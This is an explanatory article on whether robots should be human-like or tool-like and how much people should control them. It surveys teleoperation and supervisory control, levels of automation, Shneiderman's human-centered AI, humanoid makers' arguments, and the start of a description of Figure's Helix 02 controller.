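# Human-like or tool-like robots, and the case for keeping people in control of them

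## A robot's shape and who controls it

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves about or handles things in them, under the control of a computer, a person or both. Robots weld cars, clean floors, hold surgical instruments and drive around on Mars, and several companies now build robots with roughly human bodies for factories and homes. Some designers want robots to stay tools, shaped for a job and without a face or personality, which people operate or at least watch over. Others want robots with human bodies or manners that work on their own.

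Suppose someone who uses a wheelchair wants a cup from the kitchen shelf. A designer who favors tool-like robots might attach an arm to the wheelchair, with a plain gripper and a touchscreen, so that the person chooses the cup and can stop the arm at any moment. A designer who favors human-like robots might provide a machine with two hands, and perhaps legs, a voice and a name, that hears the request and works out how to fetch the cup itself. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who argues for tool-like designs, describes the disagreement as four contrasts, including one between social robots and "active appliances". Described this way, the choice seems to be between a tool-like robot that a person controls and a human-like robot that acts on its own.

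Each package, though, combines a choice about what the robot looks and acts like with a separate choice about who decides what it does. A humanoid is a robot with a torso, two arms, usually a head, and either legs or a wheeled base. Human-like cues are the face, voice, name, gestures or show of emotion that invite people to treat a machine as a person, and a robot of any shape can have them. A tool-like robot has a shape that suits its task, works through controls and displays, and lacks those cues. These features don't determine who controls the robot, as four familiar kinds of machine show.

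| | A person steers it | It runs without an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-like | Surgical robot | Robot vacuum cleaner |
| Humanoid | Humanoid that follows the movements of a person in a headset | Humanoid that runs a learned controller |

*Telerobotics*, a handbook chapter by Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues (2016), describes the da Vinci surgical system, on the market since 1999, which lets a surgeon work through small incisions with instruments that follow the surgeon's hands. Neither da Vinci nor a robot vacuum is shaped like a person, but a surgeon controls da Vinci, while the vacuum steers itself. The same humanoid robot may also be controlled by a person at one time and run on its own at another. A person in a headset can look through the robot's cameras while its arms copy the person's own, which is how some makers of home humanoids get them through difficult chores. Alternatively,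 a neural network trained on many examples of the task can turn the camera images into joint movements with nobody at the controls.

An argument about what shape a robot should have does not settle who should control it, or the reverse. The need to handle stairs, door handles and hand tools may be a good reason to give a robot a human body, but it is no reason to let the robot use a stove unsupervised. Wanting somebody to be answerable for accidents is a reason to keep a person in charge, whatever the robot's shape.

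The debate over who should control robots is also much older than today's humanoids. Spaceflight engineers argued over whether to automate work in orbit or send people to do it. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan called the framing of "humans versus robots" simplistic and self-defeating. He cared about how the two could work together, which they can do in many ways.

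### Fetching a cup, five ways

Niemeyer and colleagues place the ways of controlling a robot at a distance on a spectrum from direct control to supervisory control, with various forms of shared control in between. "Distance" here means any barrier between the operator and the work, such as a lead wall or a patient's skin, and the operator and robot are sometimes in the same room.

Teleoperation in its direct form means that a person steers the robot's movements moment by moment. To fetch the cup, the operator moves a handle (or a tracked hand), the robot's gripper follows, and the operator judges the distance to the shelf, closes the fingers, and keeps them closed all the way back. If the handle is a mechanical copy of the robot's arm, the software can link the two joint by joint:

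q_robot = q_handle + q_offset

Here q stands for the joint angles, and the offset is whatever difference there was between the two arms at the moment of connection. If the arms differ in build, the software links their tips instead:

x_robot = μ · x_handle + x_offset

The factor μ scales the movement, so a surgeon's broad gesture can become a tiny one inside the patient. Operators can usually disconnect briefly to return their hands to a comfortable position, as one lifts a computer mouse off its pad. In some systems the handle also pushes back with the forces the robot meets, so the operator can feel the cup touch the shelf.

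A human-like shape may make a robot easier to steer, even though many people associate that shape with an independent machine. A handle that copies the robot's arm is intuitive to use, and a humanoid's arm already roughly resembles the operator's own.

Shared control combines the person's commands with the machine's own corrections during the same movement. The operator still guides the arm toward the cup, but software might slow it near the shelf, keep the cup level on the way back, or maintain the grip for the operator. Niemeyer and colleagues describe a surgical version in which the robot adds the motion of a beating heart to the surgeon's commands, so the surgeon works on what looks like a still heart. Another version confines the operator's movement to a permitted region or path. Abbott and colleagues, whom the handbook chapter quotes, compare it to a ruler, which helps a person draw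 a line faster and straighter.

Under supervisory control, the person sets the goal, watches, and steps in when needed, while the machine carries out the movements. The operator taps the cup on a screen, taps the table, and presses "go". The robot plans the reach, closes its fingers until its sensors register contact, and reports that it has the cup. Engineers say that the person and machine *trade* control instead of sharing it, because they take turns controlling the whole movement. The supervisor can also be close to the robot, as when the person in the wheelchair supervises the arm bolted to the chair.

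In remote assistance, the distant person has less to do, answering questions or making suggestions but never steering. For example, a robot that finds two cups might stop and send a picture to someone in an office, who clicks on the left one so that the robot can carry on. That person may not be watching the robot before the question arrives or after answering it.

When a robot has full autonomy for this task, it receives the request and no operator takes part. Full autonomy has to be defined for a particular task because autonomy is the range of decisions a machine makes without a person, and that range depends on the job and the setting. A robot that reliably fetches a mug from a clear table may be unable to pick a wine glass out of a full sink. Even a robot vacuum, one of the most independent household machines, relies on its owner to pick up the cables first.

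Few real machines stay at one point on the spectrum between autonomy and remote control. Within ten minutes, a home robot could fetch the mug by itself, ask for help with the glass, and hand the sink over to a teleoperator, so neither "autonomous" nor "remote-controlled" would fully describe it.

### From hot cells to the Moon

Remote manipulation began in the 1940s, when Raymond Goertz, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, set out to let people handle radioactive material from behind shielding walls. His first manipulators ran on electric motors that the operator controlled with a row of on–off switches. According to Niemeyer and colleagues, they were slow and awkward and gave the operator no sense of touch. Goertz then connected pairs of arms with gears, linkages and cables; Sheridan dates the first such pairs to about 1945. The operator moved one arm with natural hand motions,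 the other repeated them inside the sealed chamber, and forces and vibrations came back through the metal. Both arms had to be of the same build and could not be far apart. Electrical connections and closed-circuit television soon removed the limit on distance, and the arms came into use on navy submarines and in the offshore oil industry, where they took over work from divers.

Distance became a new problem when the United States and the Soviet Union aimed for the Moon. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to get there and as long to return, so an operator on Earth sees the result of a movement about two and a half seconds after commanding it. William Ferrell had found in laboratory experiments in the mid-1960s that such a delay causes trouble for operators, and the same trouble then occurred with the Surveyor landers on the Moon. Operators naturally cope by moving a little, stopping,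 and waiting for the picture to update.

Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed instead, in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, that a computer at the far end make limited decisions of its own while a person supervises it "from home base". The computer handles tasks that need a fast loop between sensor and motor, such as closing the fingers until they touch or tightening them when a rock starts to slip, and that loop runs entirely on the Moon. It still takes longer to give an order and learn how it went, but the delay no longer disturbs the grip. Sheridan notes that the arrangement helps even without a delay, since a machine can react to a collision or a slipping object faster than a distant person can.

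In later space missions, the choice of control has depended strongly on delay. ROKVISS, a German arm that worked outside the International Space Station from 2004 to 2010, had a direct radio link with a delay of only about 20 milliseconds, so its operators on the ground could steer it and feel the forces it met. ROTEX, a robot that flew on the Space Shuttle in 1993, had a round-trip delay of six to seven seconds, which ruled out force feedback. Its operators could instead rehearse a task on a simulation that had no delay before sending it up. The delay for rovers on Mars is several minutes, so their drivers define the goal of a movement and the rover gets there using its own sensors.

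### What a supervisor does

The name "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing people. A supervisor gives general directions, and staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) reserve the strict sense of the term for a computer that acts on information from its own sensors. In the looser sense, the computer only expands a command into detailed motions and carries them out without adjusting them. If someone nudges a cup after the operator has told a robot to pick it up, a robot of the strict kind adjusts its reach, while one of the looser kind reaches for where the cup was. Sheridan and Hennessy add that the supervisor may not know which kind is in use, because the supervisor sees everything through the computer.

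They break the supervisor's work into five roles:

1. Plan: decide what the machine should do and set subgoals.
2. Teach: turn the plan into instructions that the computer can carry out.
3. Monitor: watch the work and make small adjustments.
4. Intervene: break in to stop a task, start another or take over by hand.
5. Learn: use the experience to plan better next time.

One example is SUPERMAN, a system T. L. Brooks was developing as a thesis project at MIT in the late 1970s. To have a robot arm remove a nut from a bolt, the operator guided the gripper to the nut once and recorded the position. The operator then used dedicated buttons to enter a short program that told the arm to grasp with a given force, turn half a revolution, and pull gently. If the pull met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm let go and repeated the cycle. Otherwise, control went back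 to the operator. The program measured positions from wherever the gripper started, so it would work for a nut at any angle. A second program dropped the nut in a box, and the operator could chain the two and save the result under a single button. While the arm worked, the operator could take over immediately by pulling on the control stick.

The five roles happen over different timescales. Monitoring and adjusting take place over short intervals, an intervention leads to new instructions after a longer one, and lessons are worked into plans more slowly still. In a later text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), Sheridan added a sixth role, diagnosis, between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosis means working out what has gone wrong, and it is a sensible addition because a person who intervenes without understanding the fault can easily make it worse.

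Because the work is intermittent, a supervisor may have attention to spare for a second machine. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) describes six stages in the development of such robots, from a person doing the work by hand to one person supervising several robots at once. The hope that remote supervision will save money rests largely on that last stage, since a robot that needs a full-time supervisor does not save on wages.

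### Ten levels, and what one number leaves out

The best-known attempt to measure how much a machine does for itself came out of undersea work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers could divide the control of underwater vehicles and their arms, and proposed a scale of ten levels. In the wording that later became standard it runs roughly as follows:

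1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if the computer decides to.
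10. It decides and does everything, and ignores the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 is larger than it looks. If the operator turns away to answer the phone, the robot stops at level 5 but carries on at level 6, where inattention counts as consent.

The main criticism of a single scale is that it combines things a designer can automate separately. One kitchen robot might recognise every cup on the shelf and label it on the screen, but leave the person to steer the arm. Another might recognise nothing, but plan the reach and grasp itself once the person taps a spot on the camera picture. Both would score somewhere in the middle of the scale, even though they automate almost entirely different tasks. They may also fail in different ways, since the first could lead its user to the wrong cup and the second could break the cup while grasping it.

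Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the scale into four functions, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. The labelling robot scores high on the first two and low on the others, while the grasping robot scores high only on the last. They also stress that automation changes the work people do and does not simply replace it, although the scale can make it seem that tasks just pass between person and machine.

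Another complaint is that every step up the scale takes something away from the person, as if more automation had to mean less human control. The ruler is a counterexample. An operator whose arm cannot stray from a safe path has more automation than before and more control when drawing a straight line.

The finer model may not predict much. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe what operators of complex systems do. They want research to move from artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real control rooms and vehicles face. Sheridan, who co-invented the ten levels, went further in the same debate. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes him as saying that a science of dividing work between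 people and machines "may be an unachievable objective", and that the design of large systems will still depend mostly on experience, art, and trial and error.

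## The case for tool-like robots under human supervision

Ben Shneiderman studied how people use computers before he turned to robots. In 1997 he held public debates with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who wanted software agents that would know their users' interests and act on their own initiative. Shneiderman wanted software that users could understand and control. In his 2021 essay *Human-Centered AI*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he recalls the debates and applies the same preference to home robots, cars and weapons.

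### Two goals and four contrasts

In 2020 Shneiderman sorted AI research by two goals. One is to emulate people in order to understand human abilities, and the other is to build useful products and services. Shneiderman (2022), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, calls both goals valuable but thinks designers make a mistake when they apply the lessons of emulation to products. A scientist who studies balance has a good reason to build a machine with two legs, because the scientist wants to understand how legs work. A company that sells a machine for carrying boxes only needs the boxes moved, so it should ask whether wheels would do.

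He finds the same mistake in four choices designers face, and for each he looks for a compromise that uses AI in a product people control.

- **Intelligent agent or powerful tool.** An agent works out what its user wants and acts on it, while a tool does what the user asks. The compromise is a tool with clever algorithms inside. A phone camera sets the focus and corrects for shaky hands, but it shows the picture beforehand and lets the user tap a different point to focus on.
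- **Simulated teammate or teleoperated device.** Here the compromise is a device that refines the movements while a person directs the work. Shneiderman's examples are the da Vinci surgical system and NASA's Mars rovers, so he uses "teleoperated" loosely, since the rovers work under supervisory control.
- **Autonomous system or supervisory control.** The machine gets the decisions that must be fast, and people get the oversight. A car might brake by itself to avoid a collision, while staff in a regional center, much like air-traffic controllers, manage the flow of thousands of cars and keep track of near misses.
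- **Humanoid robot or appliance.** Shneiderman would keep the appliance's shape and add sensors, learning and perhaps speech. His "active appliances" include dishwashers, rice cookers and even heart pacemakers. He objects to a suggestion in IBM's design guidelines that a system should "endear itself to the user".

Only the last of these is mainly about shape, and the others are mostly about control.

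### High automation with high control

Shneiderman mainly disputes the trade-off between automation and human control that Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale seems to impose. In *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2021) recalls that the first edition of his own textbook, in 1986, told designers to balance automation against human control, whereas the sixth, in 2016, told them to ensure human control while increasing automation.

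Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, replaces the single scale with two, one for how much the computer does and one for how much the person controls. Hospital devices that give patients pain medicine show how the two can vary separately:

| | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| **Much human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose | The patient squeezes a trigger, and software fits the dose to the patient and the disease |
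| **Little human control** | A drip bag delivers a fixed amount | The machine chooses doses from the time of day, activity and body sensors |

An interlock, a mechanism that blocks dangerous actions, limits how much of the drug patients can give themselves. It typically blocks further doses for 6 to 10 minutes after a squeeze of the trigger and caps the total dose over a few hours. In the design at the top right, which Shneiderman prefers, the patient also gets an explanation of the limits, and staff in a control center monitor hundreds of devices, deal with failures and study the records. A machine that chooses the dose itself is at a disadvantage because its sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels.

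He does not want every machine to combine high automation with high human control. An airbag has to open before anyone could approve it, and a pianist wants to do the playing. He also sees danger in both too much automation and too much human control. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic flight-control system relied on a single sensor. Its designers believed the system could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and nobody trained the pilots to override it. Too much human control can also kill, so a jet's reverse thrust engages only when a sensor in the landing gear detects that the plane is on the ground. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), an account of the field's foundations, still treats over-automation and over-control as separate risks.

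This is a good answer to the idea that more automation must mean less human control, and it fits how Shneiderman describes himself. When *The New York Times* portrayed him as a critic of AI, he replied that he preferred to take "positive positions", as quoted in the University of Maryland's *Shneiderman Proposes Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*.

The two scales are harder to use for choosing between robots, because Shneiderman gives no way to measure either one, leaving objective measures to future research. In one of his favorite examples, an elevator passenger picks the floor and watches the display but has no say in the speed or in which car arrives. Shneiderman considers this appropriate human control. If it is, a humanoid that accepts the order "clear the table", shows what it is doing and stops on command may give its owner about as much control as an elevator gives a passenger.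 The scales don't rule out its human shape or letting it work unwatched. Shneiderman accepts that "effective and proven designs" can run with less human supervision, as elevators did when they lost their human operators.

### Why autonomy falls short of the plan

Several of Shneiderman's allies argue, more practically, that designers repeatedly and wrongly expect robots to manage without people. David Mindell, a historian of engineering at MIT, has studied robots in the deep ocean, aviation and space. In a 2017 Robohub interview, *On the future of human-centered robotics*, he says that autonomous systems often become less autonomous when they reach real human settings. The US Air Force first imagined its Predator drones flying without human help, but they needed hundreds of people to operate them.

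Mindell accepts autonomy in a form he calls "situated autonomy", meaning machines that work very well within factories or cities, among people and infrastructure. He concludes that engineers should work on the links between robots and people instead of trying to remove the people. He has a commercial interest in this conclusion because he co-founded a company that develops technology for human-centered automation, but that doesn't change the Predator's history.

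Robin Murphy, a roboticist known for her work on disaster response, turned a similar observation into a law of autonomous robots. Any robotic system people deploy, she wrote, "will fall short of the target level of autonomy", and the shortfall creates or worsens a lack of ways to coordinate with the people who have to deal with the problem. A team that expects its robot to run alone has little reason to build a good display or a smooth handover for an operator, so when the robot gets stuck, somebody has to rescue it through an interface that was an afterthought. Woods, Tittle and colleagues (2004) likewise argue in *Envisioning human-robot coordination in future operations* that developers underestimate how much coordination with people their machines will need in complex settings.

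Murphy's law is a rule of thumb with exceptions. Airbags and elevators work without operators, though each has a narrow job in a setting that engineers largely control. The law is a better guide for robots in less controlled settings, such as a collapsed building or an unfamiliar kitchen.

The word "autonomous" is also ambiguous. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. Early Mars rovers could do more on their own than they were allowed to, because NASA feared an expensive failure and had a large team of engineers manage them closely. The paper calls this under-reliance. Giving a machine more freedom than it can handle is over-trust, which is usually the more dangerous mistake.

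Their seven myths are that:

1. Autonomy is a single thing.
2. A scale of levels is a sound basis for planning its development.
3. Autonomy is a component that engineers can add to a machine.
4. "Autonomous systems" really are autonomous.
5. Full autonomy removes the need for people and machines to work together.
6. Machines simply substitute for human work or multiply it.
7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

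The sixth is the most relevant to home robots. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that the owner of a robot that does many chores by itself becomes its supervisor. Supervising takes different skills from doing the chore, and people may do it badly, as Lisanne Bainbridge's work on the "ironies" of automation suggested in 1983. Bradshaw and colleagues accept that some jobs, such as certain kinds of manufacturing, justify minimal human involvement.

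Bradshaw and colleagues disagree with Shneiderman about teamwork. He insists that computers are not teammates, and singles out earlier work by Matthew Johnson, who wrote the seven myths with Bradshaw and two others, as an example of the mistake. Bradshaw and colleagues want machines to be "team players", whose state and actions other people and machines can observe, understand and predict. Shneiderman wants machines that are "comprehensible, predictable, and controllable". Both aims often lead to the same design, such as a screen that shows the robot's next move. The difference matters when a robot might do more than follow instructions, for example by proposing another plan halfway through a shared task. Bradshaw and colleagues want machines that can work this closely with people, while Shneiderman worries that calling machines partners makes it less clear who is in charge.

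*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), a study of 16 search-and-rescue missions, supports part of what these allies expect. The missions were adapted from the Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics contest run by DARPA, the US defense research agency. One operator thought that human help would have added only "some very high-level guiding", since the robots eventually got where they needed to go. Another found that the robots had searched much as the operator had. These robots therefore needed less steering than Murphy's law might suggest. Several times, though, operators could not work out what the robots were trying to do, and one wanted a way to tell a robot that it had finished with an area and should move on. Bradshaw and colleagues predict this problem for machines that are capable but hard to understand.

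### Answering for a robot without watching it

Shneiderman also has a moral argument for human control, which is that only people can be responsible for what machines do. He takes it partly from Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, a set of rules that a group of mostly British experts drafted in 2010. The group rejected Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics because those laws address robots as if they were people. Their own rules address the people who design, sell and use robots:

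1. Nobody should design robots solely or primarily to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents.
3. Robots are products, and should be safe and secure.
4. Robots should not deceive vulnerable users, and their machine nature should be transparent.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

For the fifth rule, Boden and colleagues propose something like Britain's car register, which records a keeper for each vehicle. They also considered Britain's approach to cats and dogs, which need no registered owner, but thought cars were the better model.

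The car register also shows why responsibility alone can't justify constant supervision. A car has a registered keeper even when it is parked and empty, and a register could likewise name the person responsible for a robot that cleans an office at night with nobody watching. The manufacturer might share the blame if a design fault caused an accident. Holding someone to account takes a known person, a reasonable standard of care and evidence of what happened. Shneiderman would supply the evidence by putting the equivalent of a flight recorder in every robot. None of this requires an operator at the controls, though the case for one is stronger where someone watching could see the danger in time to prevent an accident.

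Naming a responsible person may not settle much by itself, either. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, points out that replacing human agency with a robot's may change how people assign responsibility, and that existing systems of law and ethics may need to develop. Szollosy (2017), in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, makes the more basic complaint that the group began without an adequate understanding of what it means to be human.

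### Leaving the living model behind

The arguments so far would apply equally to a humanoid and a box on wheels. Shneiderman draws on the historian Lewis Mumford to support his preference for tool-like shapes. In *Technics and Civilization*, Mumford (1934) argued that the great technical improvements from around the sixteenth century depended on separating the mechanical from the living. As long as people expected a tree or a ship to behave like a living creature, they could hardly pick out the one function they needed and build a mechanism for it. Mumford called this "the obstacle of animism".

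One of Mumford's examples, Henderson explains in *Laying the Groundwork for The Machine*, is that nobody built a successful flying machine by copying the movement of birds' wings. A bird's flapping both holds it up and drives it forward. An airplane uses a rigid wing for lift and a separate propeller or jet for thrust, so each can be as large or fast as its job requires. Mumford also observed that the eighteenth-century inventor Jacques de Vaucanson is remembered in the history of technology for his loom, not for his lifelike mechanical duck.

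Shneiderman's household example is the washing machine. A robot that washed clothes as people once did would need arms to lift wet cloth and hands to rub it against a board. The machine people bought has a rotating drum, because its designers asked what gets cloth clean and ignored how a person does it. For dirty dishes, he suggests building a small dishwasher into the dinner table or beside it, so that an older person could slide the plates in, rather than having a robot clear the table and fill an ordinary dishwasher. He thinks waiting for a robot would weaken that person's sense of being able to manage.

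A washing machine does only part of the laundry, however. Someone still has to gather the clothes, empty the pockets, move the wet load, fold everything and put it away, and these steps happen in different rooms with clothes that keep changing shape. Separate appliances haven't taken over this work. The companies behind Laundroid and FoldiMate, two cabinet-like folding machines for the home, went out of business in 2019 and 2021. Humanoids can't do it all yet either. According to an October 2026 item on Robohub, no robot system can yet handle the whole laundry process reliably, and folding is still a challenge.

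Mumford's argument is strongest when a designer can isolate one function. A person who wants help with laundry, dishes and picking up dropped keys needs many functions, in a home full of shelves and handles made for human hands. Buying a separate machine for each task would be expensive, and some of the work is carrying things between machines. A general-purpose robot could help here, but it would not necessarily have to be a humanoid, since a wheeled base with one long arm might do much of the same work.

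Modelling robots on people can also waste the strengths of machines. Computers have sensors, databases and displays with no human counterpart, and Shneiderman thinks designers neglect them when they picture the machine as a colleague. He gives the example of a rescue robot that described its findings in text, as a human teammate might over the radio, instead of showing a photograph. Rescuers could have taken in a photograph more quickly and noticed details missing from the text.

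In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell adds that he sees no good reason to give robots a humanoid form. He considers that form a kind of dishonesty because people respond to it with feelings that the machine does not warrant. This objection seems much stronger against a smiling face than against two arms on a bare metal frame. Boden and colleagues, however, think it can be acceptable, and sometimes desirable, for a robot to give an impression of real intelligence, provided its owner can "lift the curtain" and find out what it really is.

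### What sold, and what happened next

By 2020 Shneiderman could also point to the market, where human-like machines had repeatedly failed and tool-like ones had spread.

| Product | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Bank machines with human names and personalities | Plain cash machines replaced them |
| Postal Buddy, a US post-office kiosk | The Postal Service ended the contract in 1993 |
| Jibo, a tabletop social robot | Went on sale in 2017; its maker closed down in 2018 |
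| Kuri, a small home robot with expressive eyes | Its maker, a Bosch start-up, canceled it in 2018 |
| Henn na Hotel in Japan, with robot staff | Opened in 2015; had retired over half of its 243 robots by early 2019 |
| Pepper, a humanoid greeter | SoftBank halted production in 2020, after about 27,000 robots |
| Roomba, a robot vacuum | On sale since 2002, with tens of millions sold |
| da Vinci | More than 10,000 systems in hospitals by 2025 |

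Since Shneiderman wrote, makers of both human-like and tool-like robots have run into financial trouble. Aldebaran, the French company that developed Pepper, went into receivership in 2025, and the Chinese company Maxvision bought its main assets. Amazon had agreed to buy iRobot, which makes the Roomba, but dropped the deal in January 2024 after European regulators opposed it. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 under a plan to transfer ownership to Picea, the Chinese firm that manufactured its robots.

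iRobot's bankruptcy does little damage to the case for tool-like robots, because customers still wanted robot vacuums and bought them from its rivals, several of them Chinese companies with cheaper or better models. Likewise, the closure of Jibo's maker does not show that people dislike social robots. The better evidence against Jibo's design is that no competitor went on to sell similar robots in numbers close to the Roomba's. Smart speakers did sell, and they offered many of the same services for much less money. They dropped the moving body but kept a human-like voice, and often a name, so their success counts against a social robot's body more than against human-like cues in general.

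The technology of the time may explain many of the failures. At the Henn na Hotel, the doll-shaped assistants in the bedrooms woke guests by responding to snoring as if it were a request. Pepper and Jibo came out years before language models made fluent conversation with a robot practical. Customers who returned one may have done so because it understood speech poorly, and might have kept a robot of the same shape that understood them. Since 2023, companies have also been trying humanoids in factories and warehouses, where charm matters less than the ability to do the job.

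Weak technology was a problem for the makers of tool-like robots too. The first Roombas bounced around a room with simple sensors and no map, but they cleaned the floor well enough to sell. A narrow task lets a designer succeed with a mediocre machine, whereas a face and a voice encourage people to expect abilities the robot may lack. Tool-like robots had this advantage in 2002 and in 2017, but it should shrink as robots become more capable.

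The successful products also provide little support for human supervision. A surgeon controls da Vinci throughout an operation, and its maker stresses that "Robots don't perform surgery," but cash machines and robot vacuums sold partly because they work without an operator.

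## The case for robots that act on their own and for giving them human bodies

A robot vacuum that somebody had to steer around the living room would save its owner very little work. That is the basic case for autonomy, and it applies to robots of any shape. Supporters of human bodies argue separately that buildings and tools already fit people, that one general machine could replace many specialized ones, and that a robot built like a person can learn from recordings of people. Humanoid makers such as Figure and Tesla use both arguments, but many engineers who accept the case for autonomy reject the case for a human body.

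### Why leave the operator out

Companies often buy robots to save on wages, and operators need wages too. Suppose an operator earns the same hourly wage, w, as the worker a robot replaces, and looks after n robots. Each robot costs r an hour to own and run, and works at a fraction v of the worker's speed. The robot is cheaper than the worker only if

(r + w/n) / v < w

which is the same as

r/w < v − 1/n

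If a robot works at half a person's speed and shares its operator with one other robot, it saves nothing, even if the robot is free. With ten robots to an operator, it saves money as long as it costs less than 40 percent of a worker's wage. Removing the operator raises that limit only to 50 percent, so sharing operators among many robots achieves most of the saving without full autonomy. The savings are also larger if the operators live where wages are lower. This calculation hardly matters in surgery or nuclear work, where the robot is there for precision or to keep people out of danger.

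The plans of Figure, a California company founded in 2022, depend on cutting the cost of human operators to nearly zero. In *Roadmap to a positive future powered by AI*, Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, estimates that human labor makes up about half of the world's economic output, or $42 trillion a year. He predicts that the cost of labor will fall until it equals the price of renting a robot, which can happen only if the rent doesn't include an operator's wage.

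A remote operator also needs a connection, and connections lag and drop out. A robot on a stable wheeled base can stop and wait for the signal to return, but a two-legged robot needs constant small corrections to stay upright. An operator couldn't make these corrections remotely, because people take about a fifth of a second to react to what they see, before any delay on the line, and the lean of a human-height body that starts to topple roughly triples in six-tenths of a second. So even a teleoperated humanoid needs some autonomy to stay on its feet. Operators also tend to stop paying attention when a machine rarely needs them.

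Makers of driverless cars accept the case for robots that act on their own. A car has to brake for a child before anyone in a distant office could see the picture and respond. *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that Tesla's two-seat Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, although Tesla staff still move stuck vehicles remotely. But the Cybercab is shaped like a car, and makers automate the car itself rather than put a humanoid behind the wheel of an ordinary one.

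Many warehouse robots also run without an operator, and they look like low carts. Rodney Brooks, who taught robotics at MIT and co-founded iRobot, has a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, he writes that investors have asked him why he bothers with wheels when two-legged robots will supposedly take over most human jobs within two years.

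### A body for places made for people

Adcock's roadmap describes two ways to deploy robots: build surroundings to suit them, or build them to suit the surroundings people already have. Figure chose the second and gave its robots two legs, two arms, hands, and a screen for a face. Stairs, shelves, door handles and power drills suit a human body, so a humanoid could in principle take over a job without anyone rebuilding the workplace.

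Tesla's *Master Plan Part IV* similarly presents its humanoid robot, Optimus, as another way to get monotonous and dangerous jobs done. Teslarati reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, also wrote in an essay for a Chinese magazine that the robot has a human shape because people are used to dealing with human forms. That reason concerns how people respond to the robot and gives no grounds for thinking it will work better.

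The economic argument is that a company can sell far more of a robot that does many tasks than of a machine that only folds shirts, and each robot should cost less to make as production grows. Tesla aims to make a million Optimus robots a year on its line in Fremont, California. At the company's meeting in December 2026, Musk said large-scale production should begin around the fourth quarter of 2027. The cost of making an Optimus is approaching the expected cost of a Cybercab, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026), a Chinese account of the meeting. Tesla has taken orders for the Cybercab at $29,990.

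Reaching that volume will be difficult because not enough of the parts are made. *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台！* (克雷西, 2026) reports that a million Optimus robots would need 14 million harmonic drives (the compact gearboxes in many robot joints), about six times what the world makes now. It also reports Musk's estimate that mass production is 10 to 100 times as hard as designing a prototype.

A robot with two arms on a wheeled base could also sell in large numbers, with fewer joints to buy, so the volume argument doesn't require a human body. Makers also disagree about which parts of the human body a robot needs. Agility Robotics' Digit 5 walks on two legs but has swappable grippers instead of fingers (Modern Robotics & A.I., *How do humanoid robots actually work?*, 2026).

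Each part of the body therefore needs its own justification. Hands help with tools, and long arms help with shelves. Legs help mainly with stairs, steps and cluttered floors, and many places built for people have few of these. Warehouses have flat floors because people push carts around them, and many public buildings have ramps, lifts and wide doors for people who use wheelchairs. Brooks expects humanoids to have wheels for feet, one to three arms, and often simple two-fingered grippers. He thinks people will still call them humanoids, much as they call cars "self-driving" even when remote staff occasionally help them.

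Figure answers that wheels need open floor to drive and turn, and homes often don't have it. Making a bed, for instance, means reaching the far side, sometimes through a gap between the mattress and the wall. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* reports this argument from the company's September 2026 presentation. A tall wheeled robot also needs a wide or heavy base to keep from tipping when it reaches out, whereas a legged robot can lean back or take a step. This is a good case for legs in a small house with stairs, but a much weaker one in a warehouse or a single-floor apartment with clear floors.

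### How Helix 02 controls a whole body

It is hard for a robot to walk and handle things at the same time. Lifting a pan shifts the robot's balance, and taking a step changes what its arm can reach. Engineers have usually written separate controllers for the two and switched between them, so the robot walks, stops, steadies itself, reaches, grasps, and then walks again.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a learned controller that handles the whole body at once. It has three layers, which Figure calls System 2, System 1 and System 0, and each one runs faster than the layer above it.

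| Layer | What it does | How often it runs | What Figure trained it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Turns the camera picture and the instruction into a goal | 7 to 9 times a second in the first Helix | Starts from a model already trained on images and text |
| System 1 | Turns the goal and the sensor readings into a target for every joint | 200 times a second | Robot data from the places where the robot will work |
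| System 0 | Turns the joint targets into motor commands and keeps the robot balanced | 1,000 times a second | Over 1,000 hours of human movement, practiced in simulation |

Suppose someone tells the robot to carry the bowls to the counter:

1. System 2 combines the words with what the cameras see and produces a set of numbers that represents the next goal. It doesn't plan footsteps or work out how the arms and legs should cooperate.
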